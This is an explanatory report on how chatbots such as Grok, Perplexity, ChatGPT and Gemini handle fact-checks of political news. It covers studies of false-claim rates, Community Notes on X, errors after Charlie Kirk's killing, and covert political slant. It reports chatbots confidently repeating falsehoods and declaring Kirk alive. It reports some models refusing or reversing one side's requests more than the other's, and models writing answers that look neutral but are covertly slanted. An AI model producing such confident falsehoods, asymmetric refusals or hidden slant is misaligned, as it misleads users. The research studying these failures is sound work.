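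Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts suggested that this may be because left-leaning sites publish more often. If so, a chatbot's answers could lean left even if the model has no political lean and neutrality training plays no part. Anyone who finds a slant in a chatbot's factual answers has to rule out this explanation before attributing the slant to training.

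Companies can apparently limit the influence of such sites on their chatbots. In October, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on more of them, of unknown origin, promoting Democrats in key House races. ChatGPT's responses drew on these sites, while Google's products avoided them. Google did worse with another kind of falsehood. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. This error hurt a Democrat, although the fake local sites mostly helped Democrats.

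### Reconciling accounts

Even reputable sources can make the same mistake. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media posts claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying into Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025) explain in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* that the airline Cargolux operated the flights, and that none of them landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. But The Telegraph and an Australian news site had carried the claim. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of eleven chatbots repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X cited "multiple credible reports".

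Several reports are strong evidence only if they are independent. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives the effect of independent pieces of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The likelihood ratio (LR) is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds that there was a pistol start at 1 to 1, and the department is three times as likely to announce a pistol if there was one. The announcement raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If five news sites repeat it and a reader treats them as five independent confirmations, the odds become 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, which is above 99%. The correct figure is still 75%, because the sites learned everything from the department. A chatbot makes much the same mistake when it counts the pages that agree, though it doesn't do the calculation explicitly, and this favours whichever side releases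 its statement first.

NewsGuard settled the question about the plane by checking flight numbers and writing to the tracking company. Chatbots answering a user's question generally can't do this, so they depend on someone else having done it. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* shows how strong this dependence is. Researchers gave models summaries of PolitiFact articles along with the claims to check. The best set-up scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights each type of verdict equally, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. But the summaries came from journalists who had already reached a verdict, so the models mainly had to match each claim to an existing answer. The experiment shows that models use good evidence when they have it, but it reveals little about how they perform in the hours before anyone has checked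 a claim.

Chatbots also sometimes replace what they find in their sources with their own reasoning or prior beliefs. This caused 8.2% of all errors in the BBC study and 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's. When a claim is contested, this is one of the more likely ways for a political lean from pretraining to affect a verdict. Given the same two statements, a model that tends to treat police statements about guns as false could lean toward a different verdict than one that tends to treat mayors' statements about police as false. The study didn't test for this, and most of its questions left little room for political beliefs.

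Attribution can also disappear at this step, so that "the department says he had a pistol" becomes "he had a pistol". In the BBC study, only 1.5% of errors came from losing a qualifier, such as describing a proposed law as an enacted one. That share could well be higher for open answers about disputed events, where most of the available information is somebody's claim.

### Deciding whether to commit

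In 2024 chatbots often declined to answer questions about the news. In the two weeks before the British general election that July, Gemini often refrained from answering questions about the election, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. Refusals have since become much rarer.

NewsGuard's False Claims Monitor has tracked the change. For each edition, the company picks false claims from recent news (ten in the latest editions) and asks leading chatbots about them. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) describes the three styles of prompt it uses. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The table combines results from several editions.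 The debunking figures for August were calculated by subtracting the other two figures from the total.

| Month of test | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | more than 28% | not given | not given |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise in false information between August 2024 and August 2025 to a trade-off. Chatbots gained real-time web search and stopped declining to answer, so they began to repeat whatever the search turned up. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also points to web access and to updates that made chatbots answer more questions.

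The false share of all replies did double, but among replies that weren't refusals it rose only from 26% to 35%, and the share of all replies that debunked the claim rose too. Whether users were better off depends on how harmful a false answer is. If a debunking scores 1 point, a refusal 0 and a false answer −k, the average score is 0.51 − 0.18k for August 2024 and 0.65 − 0.35k for August 2025. The two are equal when k is about 0.8. If a false answer does at least as much harm as a correct one does good, the more cautious chatbots of 2024 score at least slightly higher.

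These comparisons are rough. The share of replies with false claims rose from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025, probably more because of the choice of claims than any change in the chatbots. The malicious prompts also make the rates a poor guide to what ordinary users see. And because every claim in the monitor is false, a chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score, even though it would be wrong about the shooting if the photograph from the evidence bag showed a pistol.

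The January 2026 figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots on ten claims for the latest edition, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), but its public announcement doesn't include the results. Chatbots also still refuse some queries. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that in February 2026 Google's AI switched to answering election queries with only links.

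NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. Its own press release says it sells data for training AI models and restricting their output (NewsGuard, 2025). It also sells a browser extension, at $4.95 a month, that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Conservatives also dispute its judgement. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, objects that NewsGuard gives the Daily Wire, an American conservative site, 49.5 points and China's state broadcaster CGTN 44.5. This objection matters more for an audit of sources than for individual claims such as the one about the cargo plane, which anyone with the flight records can check.

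### Wording the answer

A chatbot can reach a reasonable verdict but not state it until late in its answer. NPR asked six chatbots about a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and then described what had been "reported". It did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end.

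NPR's journalists sensibly counted a reply as a debunking only if it opened by answering correctly or challenging the premise, analysed the claim accurately somewhere, and ended at the right conclusion. Replies that did only some of these counted as muddled. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. That may be true for someone who reads to the end, but many people won't read that far.

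Citations are not a reliable sign that a chatbot's answer is correct. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's finding that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. In the BBC study, GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least and ranked third. Six chatbots are too few to establish a general relationship between citation and accuracy.

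### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has studied how chatbots' answers change after it publishes a fact check. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing the fact check, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact doesn't report how many answers it checked, so these counts don't give an error rate.

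Most errors concerned images and videos. Most of the models mistook an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight for a real photo, and Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow's main station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error when it labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and it continued to do so after Full Fact had published. Several errors involved British politics, including Grok's false statement that Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. Full Fact didn't sort the errors by which party they would help.

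Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself after the fact check came out, and the corrected answers often cited Full Fact's articles. Grok also withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor. These corrections help anyone who asks later, but they also mean that a test run a week after an event partly measures how well a chatbot finds other people's verdicts.

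OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its programming interface, which differs from the ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google complained that Full Fact had used out-of-date models and a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. These objections are reasonable, because the tests may not reflect what ordinary users see, especially when they ask about a picture. But Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google ran it after hearing from Full Fact, when many of the fact checks were already online.

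In October 2026 the charity Full Fact published the first results of a more systematic benchmark in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Every day for ten weeks, its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some models presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

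The title describes an answer that changes from wrong to right overnight. Someone who asks only on Sunday can't tell that Monday's answer will be different. On a stable subject such as voter ID rules, such a change usually means that one of the answers was a mistake. On an unfolding event, it might instead mean that new evidence had come out, so a tester would need to record what was public each day.

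### The killing of Charlie Kirk, 10–12 September 2025

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist and ally of President Trump, at Utah Valley University. Videos of the shooting spread on X, where users can bring the chatbot Grok into a conversation. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes an exchange from shortly afterwards in which a user asked whether Kirk could have survived. Grok replied that Kirk had "faced tougher crowds" and would survive easily. When another user pointed out that the shot had hit Kirk in the neck, Grok answered that the video was a meme with edited effects.

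Here the users' premise was true and the chatbot rejected it. The false-premise tests would not have caught this mistake, because a model does well on them by doubting the premise. Training a model only for these tests might make replies like Grok's more common.

Few details about the suspect were available in the first hours. According to PolitiFact, the early misinformation resembled falsehoods that had followed other shootings. Chatbots contributed to this misinformation. *Incident 1205* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes a misidentified suspect.

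By Thursday Kirk's death was a settled fact, and any working search should have found it. Yet the AI Incident Database records that Perplexity's X account told a user that Kirk was "still alive" and that the original post contained misinformation. CBS News found a dozen replies from that day in which Grok also said he was alive. *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (The Star, 2025) attributes these errors to chatbots responding confidently even when verified information isn't available. That explanation fits the first hours, but by Thursday the chatbots either didn't find the available information or didn't use it.

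On Friday morning Governor Spencer Cox of Utah named the suspect as Tyler Robinson, aged 22. Users immediately wanted to know Robinson's politics. CBS News found that Grok called him a registered Republican in one post and a nonpartisan voter in others. Voter records listed no party affiliation. The false claim favored one side, because a Republican suspect would have been awkward for the many conservatives blaming the left. But since Grok also gave the correct answer that morning, the contradiction looks more like unreliable retrieval than a political lean.

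The motive was harder to establish than the registration. The Washington Free Beacon later asked chatbots to name a recent American assassination "motivated by right-wing ideology", and tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave Kirk's killing as the main example. The outlet presented this as evidence of left-wing bias. But the question implied that such an assassination had occurred, so the result may show only that chatbots accept premises too readily. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask the same chatbots the same question about left-wing ideology and see whether they named Kirk's killing again.

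## Fact-checking by Grok and other chatbots on X

X users can ask a chatbot about a post by tagging it in a reply. If someone claims on the evening of the hypothetical shooting that the dead man had pointed a pistol, another user can reply "@grok is this true?" Grok then posts its verdict in the same thread, where anyone can read it. Perplexity runs a similar account, and both accounts gave some of the wrong answers about Charlie Kirk's killing.

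In Community Notes, X's older fact-checking system, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, usually with links to sources, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Grok answers immediately and without this review, whereas a note may take hours to appear, and most never do.

### How a note gets approved

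Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X doesn't simply count these ratings, because the larger political camp could then approve whatever it liked. Instead, an algorithm learns from past ratings which contributors tend to disagree. In simplified form, it models each rating as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and f_u is the rater's position on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings. The term f_n measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, which is the support that the other terms don't account for. In practice the raters' positions closely match their political ideology, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

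Suppose 80 left-leaning contributors (at −1) and 20 right-leaning ones (at +1), all equally generous, rate two notes on the post about the pistol, and μ is 0.5. One note calls the department's account a lie. Everyone on the left rates it 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0. The contributors' positions on the political scale fully explain these ratings, so the note scores 0 despite its 80% support. The other note points out that neither video shows the object. Both groups give it an average of 0.65, so it scores 0.15, higher than the more popular note. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.

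This makes it hard for one camp to take over the system, but the score measures agreement rather than accuracy. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. It began with screenshots of the Associated Press website taken while the agency was updating its figures. The agency, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed the rumour. People and AI programs proposed notes, but none passed the rating process. The problem seems common with election claims. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports NewsGuard's finding that the system failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterms.

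X also never displays a note that confirms a post. Contributors can write one, but *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that X's published scoring code excludes it from display however well people rate it. If the photograph from the evidence bag showed a pistol, a note could appear under posts that said the object was a phone, but not under posts that correctly said it was a pistol.

### What users ask, and how often a note appears

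People use Grok on X for more than checking facts. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from Grok's first twelve weeks in X's threads, between March and May 2025. They used a language model to sort the requests by purpose. Requests for information, such as who was in a picture, made up 36.6%, and requests to verify something made up 17.8%. Another 12.5% invited Grok into a debate, and 9.9% were jokes. Politics was the most common topic, at 38.0% of the exchanges. The typical reply had 44 views and no likes, so a wrong verdict usually reached few people beyond the user who asked.

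The requests concerned 69,157 distinct posts, of which 4.9% received a Community Note, displayed or not. The share was 10.0% among posts that users asked Grok to verify. The number of times users asked Grok about a post did not predict whether the post would get a displayed note, which suggests that the two systems mostly operated independently.

Wack and Warren looked only at requests to verify. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained phrases such as "is this true". After removing deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 29,294 posts that users had asked about. Of these, 84.4% had no note of any kind, and 968 (3.3%) had a displayed one. Grok answered 30,390 of the sampled requests about these posts, or about thirty for every post with a displayed note. The real ratio is probably higher, because the sample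 left out nine in ten requests.

| | Bobek and colleagues | Wack and Warren |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March–May 2025 | January–February 2026 |
| Requests studied | All kinds | Requests to verify |
| Distinct posts | 69,157 | 29,294 |
| Median time for Grok to reply | 2.7 minutes | 59 seconds |
| Posts with any note | 4.9% (10.0% of those users asked to verify) | 15.6% |
| Posts with a displayed note, among those users asked to verify | 2.2% | 3.3% |
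| Typical gap between a request to verify and a displayed note | About 15 hours | 7.3 hours |

The later figures look better for Community Notes, but the samples differ, and X had begun letting AI programs propose notes in September 2025. Even at the later speed, a user who asked about the pistol at 10 p.m. would have Grok's verdict by 10:01, while a displayed note, if one appeared at all, would typically arrive after 5 a.m.

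Many notes on political posts are never displayed. In Wack and Warren's sample, 20.2% of posts about politics and government received a note, more than the average, but only 2.7% had one displayed. About 13% of the political posts with notes therefore had one displayed, compared with 21% across all topics. Bobek and colleagues also found that the odds of a displayed note were about 29% lower for political posts, after allowing for each post's popularity and other features. A note is displayed only if raters from both camps agree, and they are least likely to agree on the posts where a partisan error would matter most.

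### How often Grok says "true"

Grok answered about 24,439 of the 29,294 posts. It called 40.0% of these true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. Of the 19,042 posts that it called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. By comparison, Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". These organisations choose which claims to check and mostly choose doubtful ones, whereas users choose what Grok checks. A test made up entirely of false claims, such as NewsGuard's monitor, therefore leaves out much of what users ask Grok about.

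The 51.4% describes Grok's answers, and some of the posts it called true may have been false. To check the verdicts, the researchers gave a sample of the posts to one of Perplexity's search-based models. Among the posts that model could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This agreement makes it unlikely that Grok was answering at random, but both systems search the web and could repeat the same mistaken report. The study didn't recheck the posts after later evidence had settled the claims.

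The share of mixed answers is also uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted Grok's replies into the four categories, and two people each sorted the same 100 replies as a check. Claude and each person agreed on at least 96% of the replies that both had marked as true or false, but on only 74% overall, mainly because Claude used "mixed" more often. Grok may therefore have given definite verdicts even more often than Claude counted. On the evening of the shooting, a good answer about the pistol would have fit best under "mixed".

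Most of the answers were hard to check because only 30.4% named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% cited nothing. If Grok replied that "reports confirm" there was a pistol, readers of the thread could not tell whether those reports all came from the department's announcement.

### Notes written by AI

AI programs can now also propose Community Notes on X, though people still rate them. Li and Bakker, researchers at MIT, ran their own program on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that enough users had flagged, Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The program skipped 29.0% of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% because there was too little evidence. A chatbot tagged in a thread can rarely skip a post,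 since the user expects a reply.

The program published 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes a higher average share of "helpful" ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of the study's statistical models puts the AI notes' advantage at about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

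The tags raters attached to their ratings suggest some reasons. On posts that had both kinds of note, raters more often tagged the AI notes as well sourced (58.2% against 51.2%) and less often as argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But they also more often tagged the AI notes as unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), in many cases because the program had corrected a joke or an opinion. None of these ratings measures accuracy directly, and on the evening of the shooting most raters would have known no more than the note's author.

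Despite the AI notes' better ratings, X displayed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to their program having to wait until users had flagged a post, since later notes collect fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 against 0.18. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compared all the notes that AI and human contributors wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. The AI notes did much better, especially on politics, where X displayed 15.8% of them and 5.7% of the human ones. But the AI programs and the volunteers chose different posts, which may explain some of that gap.

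AI programs have more trouble with very recent events. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built a note-writing program for the 2026 midterms and found that many state and local government websites block automated visits, so her program often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already published. She also notes that rumours sometimes turn out to be true, so someone who knows the circumstances has to investigate them first.

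Rejected or unfinished notes can also do damage. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that wrongly disputed video of the October 2025 No Kings protest and led to public accusations that the broadcaster MSNBC had manipulated the footage. Users had shared a screenshot of the note before contributors finished rating it.

### Grok's part in Community Notes

The contrast between a lone chatbot and a community of volunteers has become less clear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by staff on X's Community Notes team, describes a program called the Community Writer, which wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. It drafts notes with Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok that X has trained further on Community Notes data. User replies such as "@grok is this true?" help determine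 which posts it receives. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026) reports that by September the six accounts running this program were writing 55% of the notes that raters approved.

X designed the Community Writer to produce as many approved notes as possible, so it will tend towards wording that both camps accept. For the pistol, that might well be a careful sentence about what the videos show. The program may be unlikely to write a note on a claim that the evidence has settled but one camp still rejects. Human raters still decide which notes X displays, which is an important safeguard, but they can only approve notes that have been proposed.

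Grok and Community Notes also influence each other's verdicts. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users repeatedly asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a damaged airport. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that 31% of Grok's replies at first said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The replies became more accurate once the post had a Community Note that Grok could cite. In the other direction, 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's trial linked to Grok. When Grok and a note agree, one may therefore be relying on the other.

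Community Notes volunteers may also be losing interest. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how Community Notes would have developed if Grok had never joined X's threads. In the three months after Grok arrived, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes were all lower than estimated. If people treat Grok as a substitute for Community Notes, they get faster answers that nobody has reviewed instead of notes checked by people with opposing views.

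### Who asks, and whose posts the bots call false

The best evidence on partisan differences comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Yet users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones.

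On posts that both bots rated, their verdicts agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The remaining third were milder disagreements. The verdict a user got therefore often depended on which bot they chose, and that choice was related to their party.

The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its API did better than the bot on X and about as well as the human fact-checkers. In a September 2026 version of the paper, which uses a larger sample of 188 posts, Wack and Warren report that Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often (57.9%) as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). But the fact-checkers disagree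 so often that the comparison can't show whether Grok's errors favour one side.

The party gap at least runs in the same direction across different systems. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* summarises earlier work by the same three researchers on Community Notes about posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Notes flagged Republicans' posts about twice as often as Democrats', although approval required agreement between raters who usually disagree. Grok was not yet available in X's threads during that period, and AI programs could not yet propose notes, so a lean in Grok is unlikely to explain the result.

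The gap on X is also the opposite of what one would expect if Musk's company had built Grok to protect Republicans. But Grok and Perplexity could share a lean because of similar training text or search results. Unequal rates alone do not establish bias in either direction, since one party's accounts may have posted more false claims. Users also chose which posts to submit, so the bots did not judge a representative sample from either party.

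An account's party also does not always show which party its claim helps. In the invented case, a Republican might post that the man was holding a phone, a claim that would hurt the federal department. If Grok wrongly called that post false, a count by author would record an error against a Republican, even if the error helped a Republican administration. To find out which side the bots' mistakes help, researchers would have to record which side each claim favors as well as who posted it.

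## How accurate sentences can still favour one side

A chatbot can get every fact about the invented shooting right and still leave the user thinking that the department, or the mayor, is probably telling the truth. Here are two answers it might give at ten in the evening:

> A suspect was killed this evening during an arrest outside an apartment building. Bystander videos show him turning and raising a dark object, and the officer stepping back. Federal officials said he had pointed a pistol. The mayor, who belongs to the opposing party, claims it was a phone but has released no evidence.

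> A federal officer shot and killed a man outside an apartment building this evening, within a second of the man raising his arm. Neither video clearly shows a gun. The mayor said the man was holding a phone. The officer's own department claims it was a pistol but has released no photograph of one.

Every sentence in both answers is true. The first answer calls the dead man a suspect, which is accurate because the officer was arresting him. Its passive opening doesn't mention who killed him, whereas the second answer makes the officer the subject of the sentence. The first includes the man's turn and the officer's step back, which make the shot look defensive. The second leaves out both and gives the timing, which makes the shot look hasty. It also mentions that neither video clearly shows a gun, but leaves out that neither clearly shows a phone.

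Both answers treat their sources just as unevenly, even though every sentence is accurate. One answer uses "said" for officials and "claims" for the mayor, and the other does the reverse. Both the mayor and the department have an interest in the outcome, but each answer discloses only one of those interests. Neither side has released any evidence about the object, but each answer criticises only one of them for this.

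### Thirty-eight techniques

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this kind of slant covert political bias. Their paper, published in May by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lists 38 techniques in seven categories. Many of the techniques come from older research on bias in news reporting. The examples in the last column apply the categories to the shooting.

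| Category | Techniques | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Which facts, cases and background go in | Including the man's turn but not the speed of the shot |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Order, space, labels and roles | Calling the man a "suspect" or a "victim" |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | Loaded words, hedges and built-in assumptions | "Officials said", but "the mayor claims" |
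| Agency and causality | 7 | Who gets the credit or the blame | "A suspect was killed" |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | Whose accounts appear, and how the answer describes them | Giving the mayor's party but not the department's interest |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Dismissing a point without addressing it | Answering a question about the officer with the mayor's record on crime |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Unequal scrutiny of claims | Asking only one side for a photograph |

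Some of the techniques, such as misrepresenting an opponent's argument, involve inaccuracy and not just slant. The list also includes false balance. The technique closest to a factual verdict is what the paper calls asymmetric skepticism, or examining one side's claims closely while accepting the other's at face value. A related sign is uneven hedging, where a model qualifies the facts that hurt one side and states the others flatly.

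In *Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots*, Vatndal, Setty and Jacob (2026) describe a study in which chatbots could get the facts right but often softened the extremism behind the attack.

### Fifty matched pairs of topics

One slanted answer proves little, because a writer can usually defend each choice in it. Phan and colleagues therefore compare how a model treats two subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of politics. In one example, when asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten harms, including cover-ups of abuse and political authoritarianism. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and then criticised blasphemy laws, extremist movements and patriarchal readings of scripture without judging the religion itself.

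The test has 50 such pairs, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and Planned Parenthood and the NRA. For each subject, the researchers asked the model to say that it was good, bad, right and wrong, and they phrased each request in five ways, such as "Argue that…" and "Tell me how…". That makes 1,000 pairs of answers per model. Another language model then judged them on two measures:

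- **Sentiment consistency** is the symmetry of the rhetoric. The judge reads both answers in a pair and decides whether they show no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- **Helpfulness consistency** is about substance. The judge reads each answer separately and decides whether it is unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

The researchers average each set of scores into a percentage, where higher is better. The sentiment percentages appear to count no bias as 100, slight bias as 50 and frequent bias as 0. If so, GPT-5.5's score of 38.0% means that its average pair falls between slight and frequent bias. The judge also records which side each asymmetry favours, but the percentages don't include this, so a low score doesn't by itself indicate a left-wing lean.

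| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* notes that no commercial model did well on both measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

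A uniformly cautious model passes the first measure but fails the second. If it answers every request with two balanced paragraphs and a remark about complexity, its answers on Obama and Reagan will match, but neither will make the argument the user wanted. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, came close to this, with the highest sentiment score of any model without the special training (48.6%) and the lowest helpfulness score (24.4%).

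Phan and colleagues argue that a model with the opposite habit, going along with whatever the user wants, will pass on helpfulness but fail on rhetoric. This doesn't follow from their scoring, because a model that praised Obama and Reagan equally lavishly would be symmetrical and could still pass on rhetoric. Grok 4.1 Fast got its best results on both measures when the request began with "Argue that", scoring 99.5% on helpfulness and 71.0% on rhetoric.

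The name "helpfulness consistency" is also misleading. The percentage is a plain average, so a model would score 50% if it helped fully with every left-coded subject and refused every right-coded one, or if it half-helped with everything. Only a score near 100% guarantees that both sides get similar help.

Helpfulness scores depended heavily on how the request was phrased. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 89% when the user asked for an argument or for evidence, but only 39% on requests like "Tell me how bad Ronald Reagan is". Those requests ask the model to state a judgement as its own, which Anthropic's rules discourage, so Claude's low overall score partly reflects that policy. A chatbot would also score lower on this measure for rightly challenging a loaded question, such as why the officer shot an unarmed man.

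Format instructions can also make a model look partisan. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a re-run of a Washington Post bias test. Removing the word limit cut the share of one-sided answers to 16.7%, and removing the whole system prompt cut it to 9.3%. With questions about fringe views also removed, Claude presented both sides every time. The two-sided answers still often showed some preference for centre-left views, which a count of one-sided answers misses.

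### Older models and Anthropic's prompt

The older models that Phan and colleagues tested show no steady improvement from one version to the next. GPT-4 scored 28.1% on rhetoric and 53.5% on helpfulness. GPT-5 did much better, at 42.6% and 86.8%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 35.4% and 50.8%, and GPT-5.5 recovered only part of the loss. Google's sentiment score barely changed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while helpfulness dropped from 85.3% to 72.8%. Claude improved modestly on both measures between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7. xAI's sentiment scores had the widest range, and Grok 4.3 did worse than Grok 3 on both measures.

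Anthropic tries to limit this one-sidedness with the system prompt on Claude.ai. To test the prompt's effect, the researchers put its public text on even-handedness before each request to Claude Opus 4.7. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many answers went from helpful to partly helpful in the judge's ratings.

Part of that fall comes from how the two sets of instructions are worded. Anthropic's prompt instructs Claude to finish a one-sided argument with opposing perspectives or disputes about the facts. The helpfulness judge allows one brief caveat and deducts points for more. Phan and colleagues conclude from the unchanged average, about 52%, that prompting alone doesn't remove covert bias. Someone who worries mainly about slant could reasonably call the same result a partial success, since the rhetoric became more symmetrical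 and the drawback was extra context that some users would want.

### Training a model to be balanced and useful

The researchers' own remedy is political consistency training, which they tried on Qwen3-14B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had a language model pick about 500 political entries from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. From these they made 500 requests of the form "Tell me how good (or bad) X is" and 500 of the form "Tell me about X".

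Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to write two reference answers to each "Tell me about X" request, one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist. Both had to look neutral and contain no incorrect claims. A judge model rated 94.4% of the pairs as clearly different in emphasis, sourcing and tone. The judge didn't check whether the claims were correct, but the ratings suggest that a model can slant almost any political subject in either direction without obvious falsehoods.

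GPT-5.5 was much worse at this task, with only 11.7% of its pairs differing as clearly. It also refused or reversed the right-wing instruction on 1.9% of topics, mostly about race and identity, but never the left-wing instruction.

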